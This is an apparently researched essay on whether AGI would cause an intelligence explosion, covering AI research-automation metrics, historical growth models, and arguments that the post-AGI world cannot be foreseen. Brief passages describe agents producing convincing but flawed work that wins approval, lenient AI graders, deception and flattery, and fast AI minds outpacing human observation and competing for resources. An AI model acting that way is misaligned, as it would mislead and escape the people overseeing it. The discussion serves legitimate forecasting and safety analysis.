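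The number of agents is also a poor guide. In August, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each had matched a good researcher, they would have made up a far larger research workforce than any AI company has ever employed. But people were still directing or supervising nearly all the work, so an agent was clearly worth much less than a good researcher.

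Anthropic also measures results instead of labour, by testing whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. It found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had not met this standard. The share of work that AI leads can therefore rise from 1 to 26 per cent without the pace of progress doubling. Meeting the standard would not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because the doubling could be a one-off speed-up.

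OpenAI's main claim, announced in September 2026, is that it has an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

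OpenAI later published estimates of how often its agents succeed on their own. The hours are the time a person would need.

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, but a longer project requires success on many such tasks. If a project consisted of five independent tasks and nobody corrected mistakes, an agent with a 46 per cent chance of success on each would complete the project about 2 per cent of the time. At the March rate of 23 per cent, the figure would be about 0.06 per cent. Doubling the success rate on short tasks can therefore make agents far more useful on long projects, but they would still depend on people to notice and repair failures.

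Success also varies by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. A single percentage for all AI research does not show these differences, and the least automated work may determine the overall pace of research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a proposed classification of research tasks that would track which ones AI cannot yet do.

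All these records come from companies that sell AI and have reasons to present it as powerful. The companies also have reasons for caution, since evidence of rapid self-improvement could bring regulation. OpenAI says its picture is partial and argues that the law should require AI companies to report such figures.

### Choosing what to research

The experiments with automatic scores cover only part of a researcher's job. A researcher also has to decide which questions matter, what evidence would answer them and when to abandon an approach. An agent can improve a score by trying one method after another, but there is usually no score for choosing the right question. The consequences of a bad choice may take months to appear, and by then it may be hard to tell which decision caused them.

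*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems detect, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. This is most likely in work that people find hard to judge. If approval were the only measure of success in such work, an agent good at producing convincing papers would have an advantage over one good at finding the truth.

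There is some evidence that AI judgement is improving. Gentic.news reports that when Anthropic compared possible next steps in its research sessions, its best model's choice beat the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues observed often made sensible small corrections, such as repeating an experiment or adding a check, but never reconsidered the whole project. That failure is consistent with Anthropic's results, because a researcher can choose well at every step and still spend months on a question that was not worth asking.

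Anthropic also reported that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026, a rise of 50 percentage points, but a language model judged success. AI reviewers were more generous than the human graders in the experiment with unpublished papers, and one tool recommended accepting early drafts. Success rates based on AI judges may therefore be too high, especially for work whose value is hard to assess.

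Developers could use a reliable AI reviewer's verdicts to train better research agents, which would make open-ended research more like the tasks that agents already do well. The AI reviewers in that experiment mostly rejected papers that deserved rejection, but a reviewer that rejected everything would do the same. Researchers would also need to give them good papers to find out whether they can tell good work from bad.

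AI research may also need less of this judgement than other sciences. Chan and colleagues stress that it has many clear measures of success, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended questions. If most progress comes from improving results on known measures, today's agents could speed it up considerably while people still choose the directions. In a related criticism, METR said Anthropic's risk report had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

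### From today's agents to full AGI

The failures of today's agents are weak evidence about what would follow full AGI. By definition, full AGI could recognize a promising question, abandon a bad approach and manage a budget at least as well as a good researcher. Current agents' failures at these tasks may suggest that full AGI is further away, but they do not show that AI would improve slowly once full AGI arrived. Human code review is also a bottleneck today, but full AGI could review code itself, and people would slow the work only if they insisted on checking it.

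Today's successes are also limited as evidence for an explosion. They show that AI can do more and more of the work, which full AGI would do anyway, but not how much each improvement would speed up the next, or whether good ideas would become harder to find faster than AI researchers became more productive.

However, some limits in these experiments would also apply to full AGI because they come from the work itself. The five agents in the alignment study could test about 150 methods in 48 hours only because each test took 30 minutes of training. With five tests running at a time, that is about 30 rounds. If each test took three months, as a large training run might, 30 rounds would take seven and a half years. Full AGI might choose its tests well enough to need only five rounds, but these would still take fifteen months unless it could run more tests at once or learn what it needed from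 smaller ones.

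## Historical comparisons

Experiments on today's agents cannot show what full AGI would do, so people also look for earlier events that resemble it. The most common comparisons are the acceleration of the world economy, the evolution of the human brain, technologies that helped to improve themselves, and sudden jumps in the ability of AI programs.

### Long-run economic growth

World economic output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained this acceleration with two assumptions. The first is that an idea takes the same resources to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves technology twice as fast. The second is that for most of history, better technology increased the population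 rather than income per person. Together, these assumptions imply that a population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

In Kremer's figures, the growth rate of world population rose roughly in proportion to population itself. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold, from 4 million to 3 billion, and its annual growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045 to 2 per cent. Kremer also found that among societies with no contact with one another, those with larger populations advanced faster technologically. AGI could create a similar but faster feedback loop between population and technology, in which the population grows by copying AIs instead of by having children.

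In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) modeled two million years of world output as three successive periods of steady exponential growth. He treated the growth of animal brains as an earlier period.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | not known |
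| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold |

If a new mode brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At two weeks per doubling, output would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

The pattern has one apparent success. Someone who knew only the doubling times for brains, hunting and farming would have expected industry to double output every 3.7 to 6 years, close to Hanson's figure of 6.3. But nobody has observed the world economy doubling in 6.3 years. That figure is the doubling time Hanson's fitted curve was approaching, and the latest doubling took 19 years.

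The forecast also depends on the form of the model. When Hanson fitted the data with a simple sum of four exponentials, the average error hardly changed, but the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson claimed only that the history "weakly suggests" a much faster mode.

A single accelerating curve also fits much of the record. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) models world output since 10,000 BC as one process that random shocks can speed up or delay. In the best fit, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent. Starting from 2019, the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, in a median year of 2047. The probability that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69, which accounts for random shocks but not for errors in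 fitting the curve or the possibility that the equation is wrong.

There are signs that Roodman's model does not fully fit the history of economic growth. Roodman repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to one date and then simulated output at the next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in more than 90 per cent of the simulations, so the industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model predicted. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies.

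Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, does not expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then crashed.

### Poor data and the end of the acceleration

Much of the ancient population data is guesswork. Kremer and Hanson both depend on a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, found that for most countries the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. For 35 per cent of countries, the atlas gives the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for the year 1 by saying that it fitted the rising curve they expected. Anyone who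 fits a curve to these numbers may partly be recovering the compilers' assumptions.

Uncertainty about early population sizes is a serious problem for claims about the exact shape of growth, but it doesn't change the conclusion that growth accelerated. If 40 million people were alive in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, average population growth up to the year 1 would have been about 0.014 per cent a year instead of about 0.04 per cent. Both rates are tiny compared with the 2 per cent of the 1960s.

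If economic growth has followed a smooth curve, acceleration is normal and should resume. If the growth rate has risen in steps, it can stay steady for centuries, and two or three past steps are too few to predict when the next will come. AI Impacts, a research group, found an abrupt change in the early record. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, whereas every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. That finding depends on the same uncertain estimates.

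*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines whether the growth rate rose steadily with the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. In a reply to that post, Roodman pointed out that the rise need not be proportional, because any lasting tendency for a larger economy to grow faster would eventually take his curve to infinity.

The acceleration has also stopped, at least for now. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Davidson (2021) observes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. He attributes both the acceleration and its end to changes in population growth. More output once led to more people, who had more ideas, but as countries grew richer, families began to have fewer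 children.

On this explanation, AGI could restart the acceleration by letting companies turn output into more workers again. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that models with diminishing returns to research can account for steady growth since 1880 and still predict faster-than-exponential growth if more output leads to more people. The explanation is reasonable, but steady growth since 1880 cannot confirm it, because growth would have been just as steady if the acceleration had ended for good.

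Recent growth may not be exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points every year, it grows 2 per cent in the first year but only 1 per cent in the year after it reaches 200. Economic history can therefore provide evidence for a rising, constant or falling growth rate, depending on the period and the measure.

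### Brains and culture

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on a blog whether AI could improve suddenly enough for one project to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky argued partly from human evolution, and developed the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are only about three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated several million years ago, a short time in evolution. But people have built cities and travelled to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable.

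Yudkowsky inferred that fairly modest changes to a brain can bring very large gains, and that returns did not diminish sharply as apes evolved into humans. He saw no reason why they would start to do so just above the human level. An AI that improved itself would also become a better designer, whereas natural selection worked without foresight and did not get better at design as brains improved.

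Hanson gave more credit to culture and trade, which let people build on discoveries they could never have made alone. The timing supports him, because our ancestors had brains much like ours long before they achieved most of what now separates us from chimpanzees. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and according to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, technology advanced extremely slowly for almost all of that time. Farming, metalworking, writing and cities all appeared within roughly the last 10,000 years.

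Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees that grow up among people do not learn to read or do physics. Some change in the brain probably let people accumulate knowledge, which then produced most of the gains. If so, the comparison with chimpanzees shows how much a species can gain by crossing one threshold. AI systems that learn from human writing already have much of the knowledge people accumulated after crossing it, and nobody knows whether there is another threshold above the human level. AI might still accumulate knowledge far faster than people do, because a developer can copy what one system has learned to all the others.

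Hanson's reply is a stronger objection to the idea that one project would suddenly pull ahead than to an intelligence explosion. He argued that new ideas leak and that every team relies on tools and knowledge from elsewhere, so the whole world would tend to advance together. Still, his growth modes allow for a world economy that doubles every few weeks.

### Technologies that improve themselves

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and people have used tools to make better tools for much longer. If such feedback loops easily led to explosive growth, it would probably have happened already. Instead, income per head in the United States has grown an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820.

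In the 2008 debate, Hanson cited the American engineer Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s, Engelbart's laboratory developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext, and he planned to use each set of tools to build a better one. The inventions spread around the world, but the laboratory never pulled far ahead of everyone else.

In his paper on growth modes, Hanson notes that fast-growing parts of an economy almost always slow down when the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. Computer hardware doubled in power every one to two years for decades without bringing the rest of the economy up to its pace. At one doubling every 18 months, hardware would improve about a million-fold in 30 years, while an economy that doubled every 15 years would grow fourfold.

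Growth may also have been steady because people still did an essential part of the work. A faster chip lets engineers test a circuit sooner, but they still have to decide what to build. Unlike every earlier tool, full AGI could make those decisions too.

However, the human share of the work cannot fully explain the record of earlier tools. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, and growth in the leading economies has not clearly sped up. Tadepalli's model offers a possible explanation, because in it growth speeds up only if the human share shrinks fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. The record is therefore good evidence that a feedback loop alone does not cause an explosion, but weak evidence about a loop that needs no people.

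A broader argument is that every self-reinforcing process in Earth's history has eventually reached a limit. A forest fire burns until it runs out of fuel, and an invasive species spreads until it has filled the territory that suits it. The rapid appearance of new kinds of animal in the Cambrian period also ended. The Earth would not still be habitable if any such process had escaped all limits, so AI would have to be the first exception.

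The argument that growth eventually meets limits counts against endless growth, but hardly anyone predicts that. A limit may come very late, as when a fire goes out only after destroying a forest. The historical record is also subject to a selection effect. If an earlier process had made the Earth uninhabitable, nobody would be here to record it, so people would find a history without such disasters even if they were common on other planets.

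### Jumps in game-playing AI

AI research has also produced some very fast jumps. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. In 2017, DeepMind trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

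A Go program passed through the whole range of human skill in days without studying any human games, which shows that progress need not stop at the human level. It also weakens the case for Hanson's emphasis on inherited culture, at least for Go.

AlphaGo Zero improved quickly, but Go is unusually easy to practise. The rules never change and a computer can score a finished game immediately, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games. No AI could gain experience of diplomacy or drug trials as easily. AlphaGo Zero also did not redesign its own learning method, which was the work of DeepMind's researchers, so its progress did not involve recursive self-improvement.

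Skill at Go also did not transfer to other games. DeepMind later used a similar method for chess and the Japanese game shogi, but had to train a separate program for each. Even within Go, superhuman ability can have gaps. In 2023, an amateur repeatedly beat one of the strongest programs with a tactic that another program had discovered.

A jump in one domain is evidence mainly about other domains where practice takes few resources and a computer can score the result. Some parts of AI research, such as making an algorithm run faster, are like this. The jump in Go makes a rapid rise in those skills more plausible, but it provides little evidence that general ability would rise with them.

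### Which comparison to use

A forecaster who relies on past cases has to decide which ones to use. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn noted that every event belongs to many classes, and that its estimated probability may depend on which class is chosen. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. AGI belongs to at least three classes with very different histories.

| AGI as a case of | Past cases | Forecast |
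|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Steam engines, electricity, computers and many others | Income per head in leading economies keeps growing by about 2 per cent a year |
| New growth modes | Hunting, farming and industry | World output doubles every few weeks |
| New intelligent species | Humans | The newcomer comes to dominate, on no clear timescale |

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished the "inside view", which relies on the details of a case, from the "outside view", which starts from the record of similar cases. They found that adding an outside view makes forecasts more accurate. This is easiest to do when it is obvious which past cases are similar. Someone estimating the cost of a new railway can look up what earlier railways cost, but AGI forecasters have no comparable record.

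The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended forecasting from the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. This rule does not identify a clear class for AGI. There are thousands of new technologies, but almost none could take over the work of inventing their successors. New growth modes are a much narrower class, but it has only three members, and Hanson could compare one of them only with the growth of animal brains.

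The class of growth modes is also flawed because its members are defined by their results. Farming and industry are included because they transformed growth across the whole economy. Electricity and computers also changed daily life greatly, but Hanson's model does not include either as a separate mode. To include AGI, a forecaster must already believe that it would transform growth, which is the question the comparison was meant to answer. The class of new intelligent species has a similar problem, since people would probably not think of it if humans had remained a minor species of ape.

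Averaging the forecasts still requires choosing how to divide history into reference classes. If the three classes get equal weight, new technologies count for a third. Someone who lists steam, electricity and computing as separate classes could raise their combined share to three-fifths without any new evidence. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly finds it unclear whether forecasters should focus on the very long acceleration in growth or on recent stagnation.

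Forecasters would do better to choose past cases that share the relevant cause. By this standard, Kremer's history is more informative than the record of ordinary inventions, because AGI would increase the number of minds looking for new ideas and most inventions do not. But this choice depends on a theory of why growth accelerated, so it relies on the inside view again. Past growth rates also can't be applied directly to AI. Kremer's loop ran through food and births, and each round took a human generation, whereas an AI loop would run through experiments, training and chips. Forecasters would still have to estimate its speed from the returns to AI research and the time each round takes.

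## Arguments that the world after AGI cannot be foreseen

People could know how fast AI would improve without knowing what the world would be like afterwards. Some writers argue that nobody could know this in advance, however much evidence they had. Their reasons differ and do not all rule out the same kinds of forecast.

### Minds greater than ours

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought that science-fiction writers had felt the difficulty first. They had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led them to something unknowable much sooner. As for what would happen a month or two after superhuman intelligence appeared, he could offer only an analogy with the rise of humankind. His reasoning amounts to this:

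1. Soon after AGI, minds far more capable than ours will shape events.
2. People cannot model minds far more capable than their own.
3. Forecasting events requires a model of the minds that shape them.
4. Therefore people cannot forecast events after that point.

The first premise requires more than full AGI. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. People already have a fair model of human-like minds, so the argument applies fully only to strong superhumanity. In a slow transition, forecasts could still work for years after full AGI.

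Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, made a similar point about timing. He argued that most thoughtful people would agree we can hardly imagine our descendants' world after a billion years of better technology, and that Vinge's claim is radical because it puts a change of that size within a few years. How far anyone can forecast beyond AGI therefore depends partly on whether there is an intelligence explosion.

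Hanson had organized a debate on Vinge's idea that year. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, including Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week email discussion followed. Vinge was used to critics who doubted that machines could ever match people, but he noted that the most frequent criticism this time was of his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

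Hanson disputed the second premise. Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly. He argued that a creature capable of abstract thought might understand a greater mind in general terms, if slowly, and that groups of people already understand things that no single member does. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He had also come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, in which case most of its superiority would lie in something like an extraordinarily good intuition.

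The third premise is weaker. The programmer Hal Finney pointed out that butterflies avoid people without understanding anything about them. A butterfly's simple rule of keeping away from large animals covers the feature of human behaviour that matters most to it. But the same rule is useless against pesticides and the ploughing of meadows. Simple rules work for dangers that resemble old ones, and a forecaster would not know in advance which dangers those were.

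Bostrom suggested forecasting from the values of whoever creates the first superintelligence. The superintelligence could use very advanced technology to make the world fit those values closely. The future would then follow one of a few "tracks", each ending in the state that best satisfies some value. A forecaster who knew the plausible values could list the tracks without following the superintelligence's reasoning. Bostrom accepted that people might still not be able to work out what each end state would physically look like, or imagine living in it.

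His method assumes that developers can give an AI the values they intend. They cannot yet do so reliably. Deception and flattery, the problems Chen and colleagues' agents worked on, are examples of this failure. The method also works less well if many AI systems with different values compete or bargain, since the result might match none of their goals.

In his reply, Vinge gave up much of the original claim, saying only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, although his intuition still favoured the stronger version. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from physics, where it marks the point at which a simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed. A singularity in that sense is a reason to look for a better model rather than to stop modelling. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

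Vinge's essay contains forecasts about the period he called unknowable. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. Moral ideas that assume separate, unchanging individuals would therefore fit them badly. He reasoned from what software can do, without any model of what such minds would think.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

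The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict history even when only human minds are involved. His target was "historicism", which Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* explains as the view that scientific laws allow us to predict the future. Marxists held such a view when they claimed that economic laws doomed capitalism. As *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, Popper had first argued only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have refuted it on strictly logical grounds:

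1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper supported the second premise by arguing that anyone who could predict the content of a future discovery would already know it, so the discovery would not be a future one.

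This argument matters more with AGI, because if research went twenty times faster, five years would contain a century's worth of discoveries, and a five-year forecast would be as hard as a hundred-year forecast is today. Popper held that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results, so the problem would apply to a superintelligence too.

However, the contradiction arises only if the forecast contains the discovery itself. People at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. Mises Wire objects more directly that Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge we do not have now. A professor might likewise tell students that they can't know the answers they don't know, which is true but does not show that the exam contains any questions they can't answer. We expect unforeseen discoveries to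 change history because of past experience, not logic. This expectation is very reasonable, but it is itself a forecast, and Popper's case depends on it.

Popper's argument also leaves room for probabilistic forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new AI design has a 50 per cent chance of working, and expects a test next year to change her estimate to either 90 or 10 per cent, with equal probability. Her views are consistent because the average of 90 and 10 is 50. She can predict how much the test will change her estimate without knowing whether it will go up or down. The part of Popper's reasoning that survives is that if she were sure the test would raise her estimate to 90 per cent, her estimate should already be 90 per cent.

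Popper also accepted conditional forecasts, writing in the same preface that economists can test their theories by predicting what will happen under given conditions. Such forecasts would be less useful after AGI, because new knowledge could change the conditions. For example, an economist can say that a shortage of copper will raise its price unless someone finds a substitute. If AI systems were inventing new materials every week, nearly all the uncertainty in that forecast would be about whether one of them could replace copper.

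In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch, who admires Popper, distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A prediction is a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, whereas a prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet. An example from his earlier book *The Fabric of Reality* shows how easily a prediction can become a prophecy. Physics describes how the Sun will change over billions of years if nobody interferes. But the Sun's colour in the distant future also depends on whether intelligent beings learn to control stars and choose to do so, so even an astronomer's forecast assumes something about how knowledge will grow.

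Deutsch concluded that people cannot assign probabilities to the future of civilization because they do not yet know the possible outcomes. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to list every possible future, but it matters less for a yes-or-no question, such as whether people will be alive in 2200. Both possible answers to that question are already known, whatever anyone invents in the meantime, though the evidence may still be too thin to justify a probability for either.

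### A world that nobody has observed

In a different passage, which Farnam Street quotes, Popper wrote that watching a single caterpillar develop, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Human history is also a single process, and nobody has watched another civilization reach AGI.

Applied to AGI, the argument is that every regularity forecasters rely on comes from a world without AGI, and that observing a regularity under one set of conditions gives no reason to expect it under very different ones. So if AGI would make conditions very different, past experience supports no forecast of what follows it.

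As it stands, this argument would rule out many forecasts that turned out well. Nobody had seen a nuclear explosion before July 1945, but physicists had a theory they had tested on much smaller amounts of material. At the first test, in New Mexico, they bet on results ranging from no explosion to one equal to 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual figure was about 20,000 tons. They could not have used the same theory to predict how governments would behave once several had the bomb.

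The argument also cannot rest on the general problem of induction, David Hume's point that past regularities cannot prove that the future will resemble the past. That problem applies equally to predicting tomorrow's sunrise, so it gives no special reason to doubt forecasts about the world after AGI. Anyone who thinks that forecasts work before AGI but fail after it has to explain what AGI would change.

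Steam engines, electricity and computers changed what people could do, but people still made the decisions. Human motives, lifespans and mental limits stayed roughly the same. Many economic and political regularities depend on these traits and may not apply to AI systems. For example, birth rates fall as countries grow richer, but that would not limit the number of AI systems.

The laws of physics, by contrast, do not depend on who makes the decisions. AI researchers might discover that present theories are incomplete, but any new theory would have to agree with the old ones wherever experiments have confirmed them. Relativity replaced Newton's theory, yet engineers still use Newton's equations to design bridges. Mathematics is at least as secure. Regularities that depend on competition or scarcity fall between physics and human habits, since they would continue only if competitors still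 wanted the same limited resources.

The regularities most likely to hold after AGI, such as the laws of physics, exclude the fewest futures. Physics rules out messages that travel faster than light, but it permits an Earth covered with gardens, computers or ruins. To choose among these, a forecaster needs assumptions about motives and institutions, the things AGI is most likely to change. Past trends cannot settle the choice without further assumptions, because a finite set of measurements fits many different futures, as Ord showed for growth curves.

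Popper's caterpillar also shows how a better understanding of causes can help with prediction. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch naturalist Jan Swammerdam dissected a caterpillar and found the beginnings of wings folded up inside it, which no one could have seen from the outside. But Swammerdam already knew what a butterfly was. Someone who had never seen one might have found the same folds of tissue and had no idea what they were for. Researchers who study today's AI for signs of what it will become are in that person's position.

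### What anyone could observe

A forecaster who cannot see far ahead can still watch events and correct mistakes. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives a reason to doubt that this would work during an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds, the "insiders", and ordinary people who watch from outside. His argument runs as follows:

1. The insiders will soon think and act too fast for outsiders to follow.
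2. If the insiders' whole world speeds up evenly, they will notice no change themselves.
3. Therefore an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone observing it.

At first, outsiders could record the insiders' activity and study it in slow motion. But if the insiders lived a million times faster than we do, playing back one day of recordings at a speed humans could follow would take about 2,700 years. Eventually the recording equipment would fail to keep up, and outsiders could measure only coarse properties such as heat. The data might not help, because information compressed as far as possible looks exactly like random noise. Hutter doubts that outsiders would by then associate what they saw with intelligence.

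If the insiders' thoughts and surroundings all ran twice as fast, every clock in their world would still match their sense of time. They could detect the change only by looking at the outside world, which would seem to slow down. If they instead used the extra computing power to add more individuals, their society might achieve more, but no individual would become more intelligent.

The second premise covers only increases in speed. If the insiders became more intelligent, they could solve problems in fewer steps, or solve problems they couldn't solve before, and they would see this in their own records. Hutter calls his scenarios caricatures and expects a real society of this kind to contain faster and slower minds that could compare themselves with one another. He still thinks an explosion might be unobservable, but his examples support this much better for an explosion in speed than for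 one in intelligence.

Even if the insiders' thoughts looked like noise, outsiders could still learn from what the insiders used and produced. Encrypted internet traffic already looks random to anyone without the key, but engineers can measure how much there is, where it goes and how much electricity it uses. People could likewise count the chips and power stations the insiders controlled, and test any medicine or machine they supplied.

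How much people would notice also depends on what the insiders do with matter. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, and people could watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, they convert more and more matter into computers of the same efficiency. People would notice this even without understanding the insiders, because they would have to compete with them for resources and would probably lose.

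Hutter's argument limits which forecasts anyone could check. It might be impossible to confirm that average machine intelligence had risen a thousandfold, especially as he also suspects that intelligence has an upper limit and depends on the scale used to measure it. A forecast that people will control less than half of the world's electricity would be easy to confirm, provided someone was still there to measure it. Hutter also makes some forecasts himself. For example, he expects that if many software minds compete, those that seek computing resources will spread and the others will disappear.

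### Details, broad features and probabilities

People who call the future after AGI unforeseeable may mean any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

| Claim | What nobody can justify | A forecast it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| No details | A specific account of later events or inventions | How AI systems will settle disputes with one another |
| No broad features | A confident statement about the general outcome | People will keep control of most resources |
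| No probabilities | Any judgement that one outcome is likelier than another | People are more likely than not to survive the first century after AGI |

The arguments of Vinge and Popper are good reasons to think that the details of the world after AGI cannot be foreseen. Those details would depend on particular inventions and decisions, many of which would come from minds that can think of things we cannot. But people cannot foresee such details in ordinary life either. Nobody in 1990 could have described the websites of 2020, though some people correctly expected computer networks to become important.

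The second claim follows from the first only if broad features are no easier to forecast than details, and they often are easier. If someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, the chance of correctly guessing the whole sequence is about 1 in 10^301, but the chance of getting between 450 and 550 heads is about 99.9 per cent. In an email discussion of the singularity, someone argued that the range of possible developments would suddenly explode, so nobody could easily assign a probability to each one. Hanson, in *Re: The Singularity*, replied that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. He also asked why the range should explode so suddenly.

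The coin example works because no single toss matters much and the tosses do not affect one another, but history after AGI may not be like this. On Bostrom's picture of tracks, the values of one early system could determine everything that follows, so a small detail would decide even the broadest feature. The second claim is therefore plausible for some features and not for others, and a forecaster has to ask of each feature whether many different routes lead to it or whether it depends on a few early events.

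The third claim is far stronger, and none of the four arguments establishes it. Vinge did not apply it to the singularity itself. During the 1998 discussion, he ranked several possibilities by likelihood, putting a very sudden takeoff first and no singularity second, although he called betting on them foolish. Deutsch comes closest to making a general case for the third claim, but his reason applies best when nobody can list the outcomes. Some philosophers would go further and assign default probabilities even without evidence, but that is much more disputed.

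Arguments that the world after AGI cannot be foreseen apply to comforting forecasts as well as frightening ones. Someone who says that AGI will create as many jobs as it destroys, because earlier machines did, is relying on patterns from a world without AGI. So is someone who expects AI to remain a tool because every earlier machine did. If nobody can foresee whether AGI will lead to catastrophe, that uncertainty is not evidence that the danger is small.

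Calling the outcome unforeseeable is itself a claim about the world after AGI, because present-day forecasts would work fairly well if life went on much as before. Anyone who is sure that these forecasts will fail is therefore predicting large and surprising changes, and needs evidence for them. A more modest sceptic, who says only that present evidence does not justify a forecast, does not need such evidence and accepts that the world after AGI could be ordinary. Vinge's essay makes the bolder claim, since he expected the new era to be "simply too different" to fit our ideas of good and evil.

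The strongest version of the argument holds that nothing about the period after the singularity can be known. Bostrom observed in 1998 that people would then have no reason to try to influence that period, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. In his later essay *The Future of Humanity*, he criticized Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who had called predictability irrelevant to preparing for the future and recommended a foundation of knowledge and a capacity to learn instead. But learning from experience helps only if the lessons will still apply later, so relying on it also requires a forecast.

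## Predictions that do not need the details

If broad features of the future are easier to foresee than details, people may be able to infer some of them without knowing what an AGI will think or do. They have tried to infer these features from an AI's superior skill, the means that are useful for most goals, economics, and the limits that physics and mathematics place on any agent.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

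The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its exact moves, because otherwise they could have played as well as it did. But they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than the moves. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty". Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that as a program becomes more capable, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome.

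The winner of a chess match can be much easier to predict than the moves. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a draw counts as half a point. A 400-point advantage gives an expected score of about 0.91. If there are no draws, the stronger player will win at least six games out of ten about 99.9 per cent of the time. But a spectator with a 50 per cent chance of guessing each of that player's moves would have about a one in a trillion chance of guessing forty in a row.

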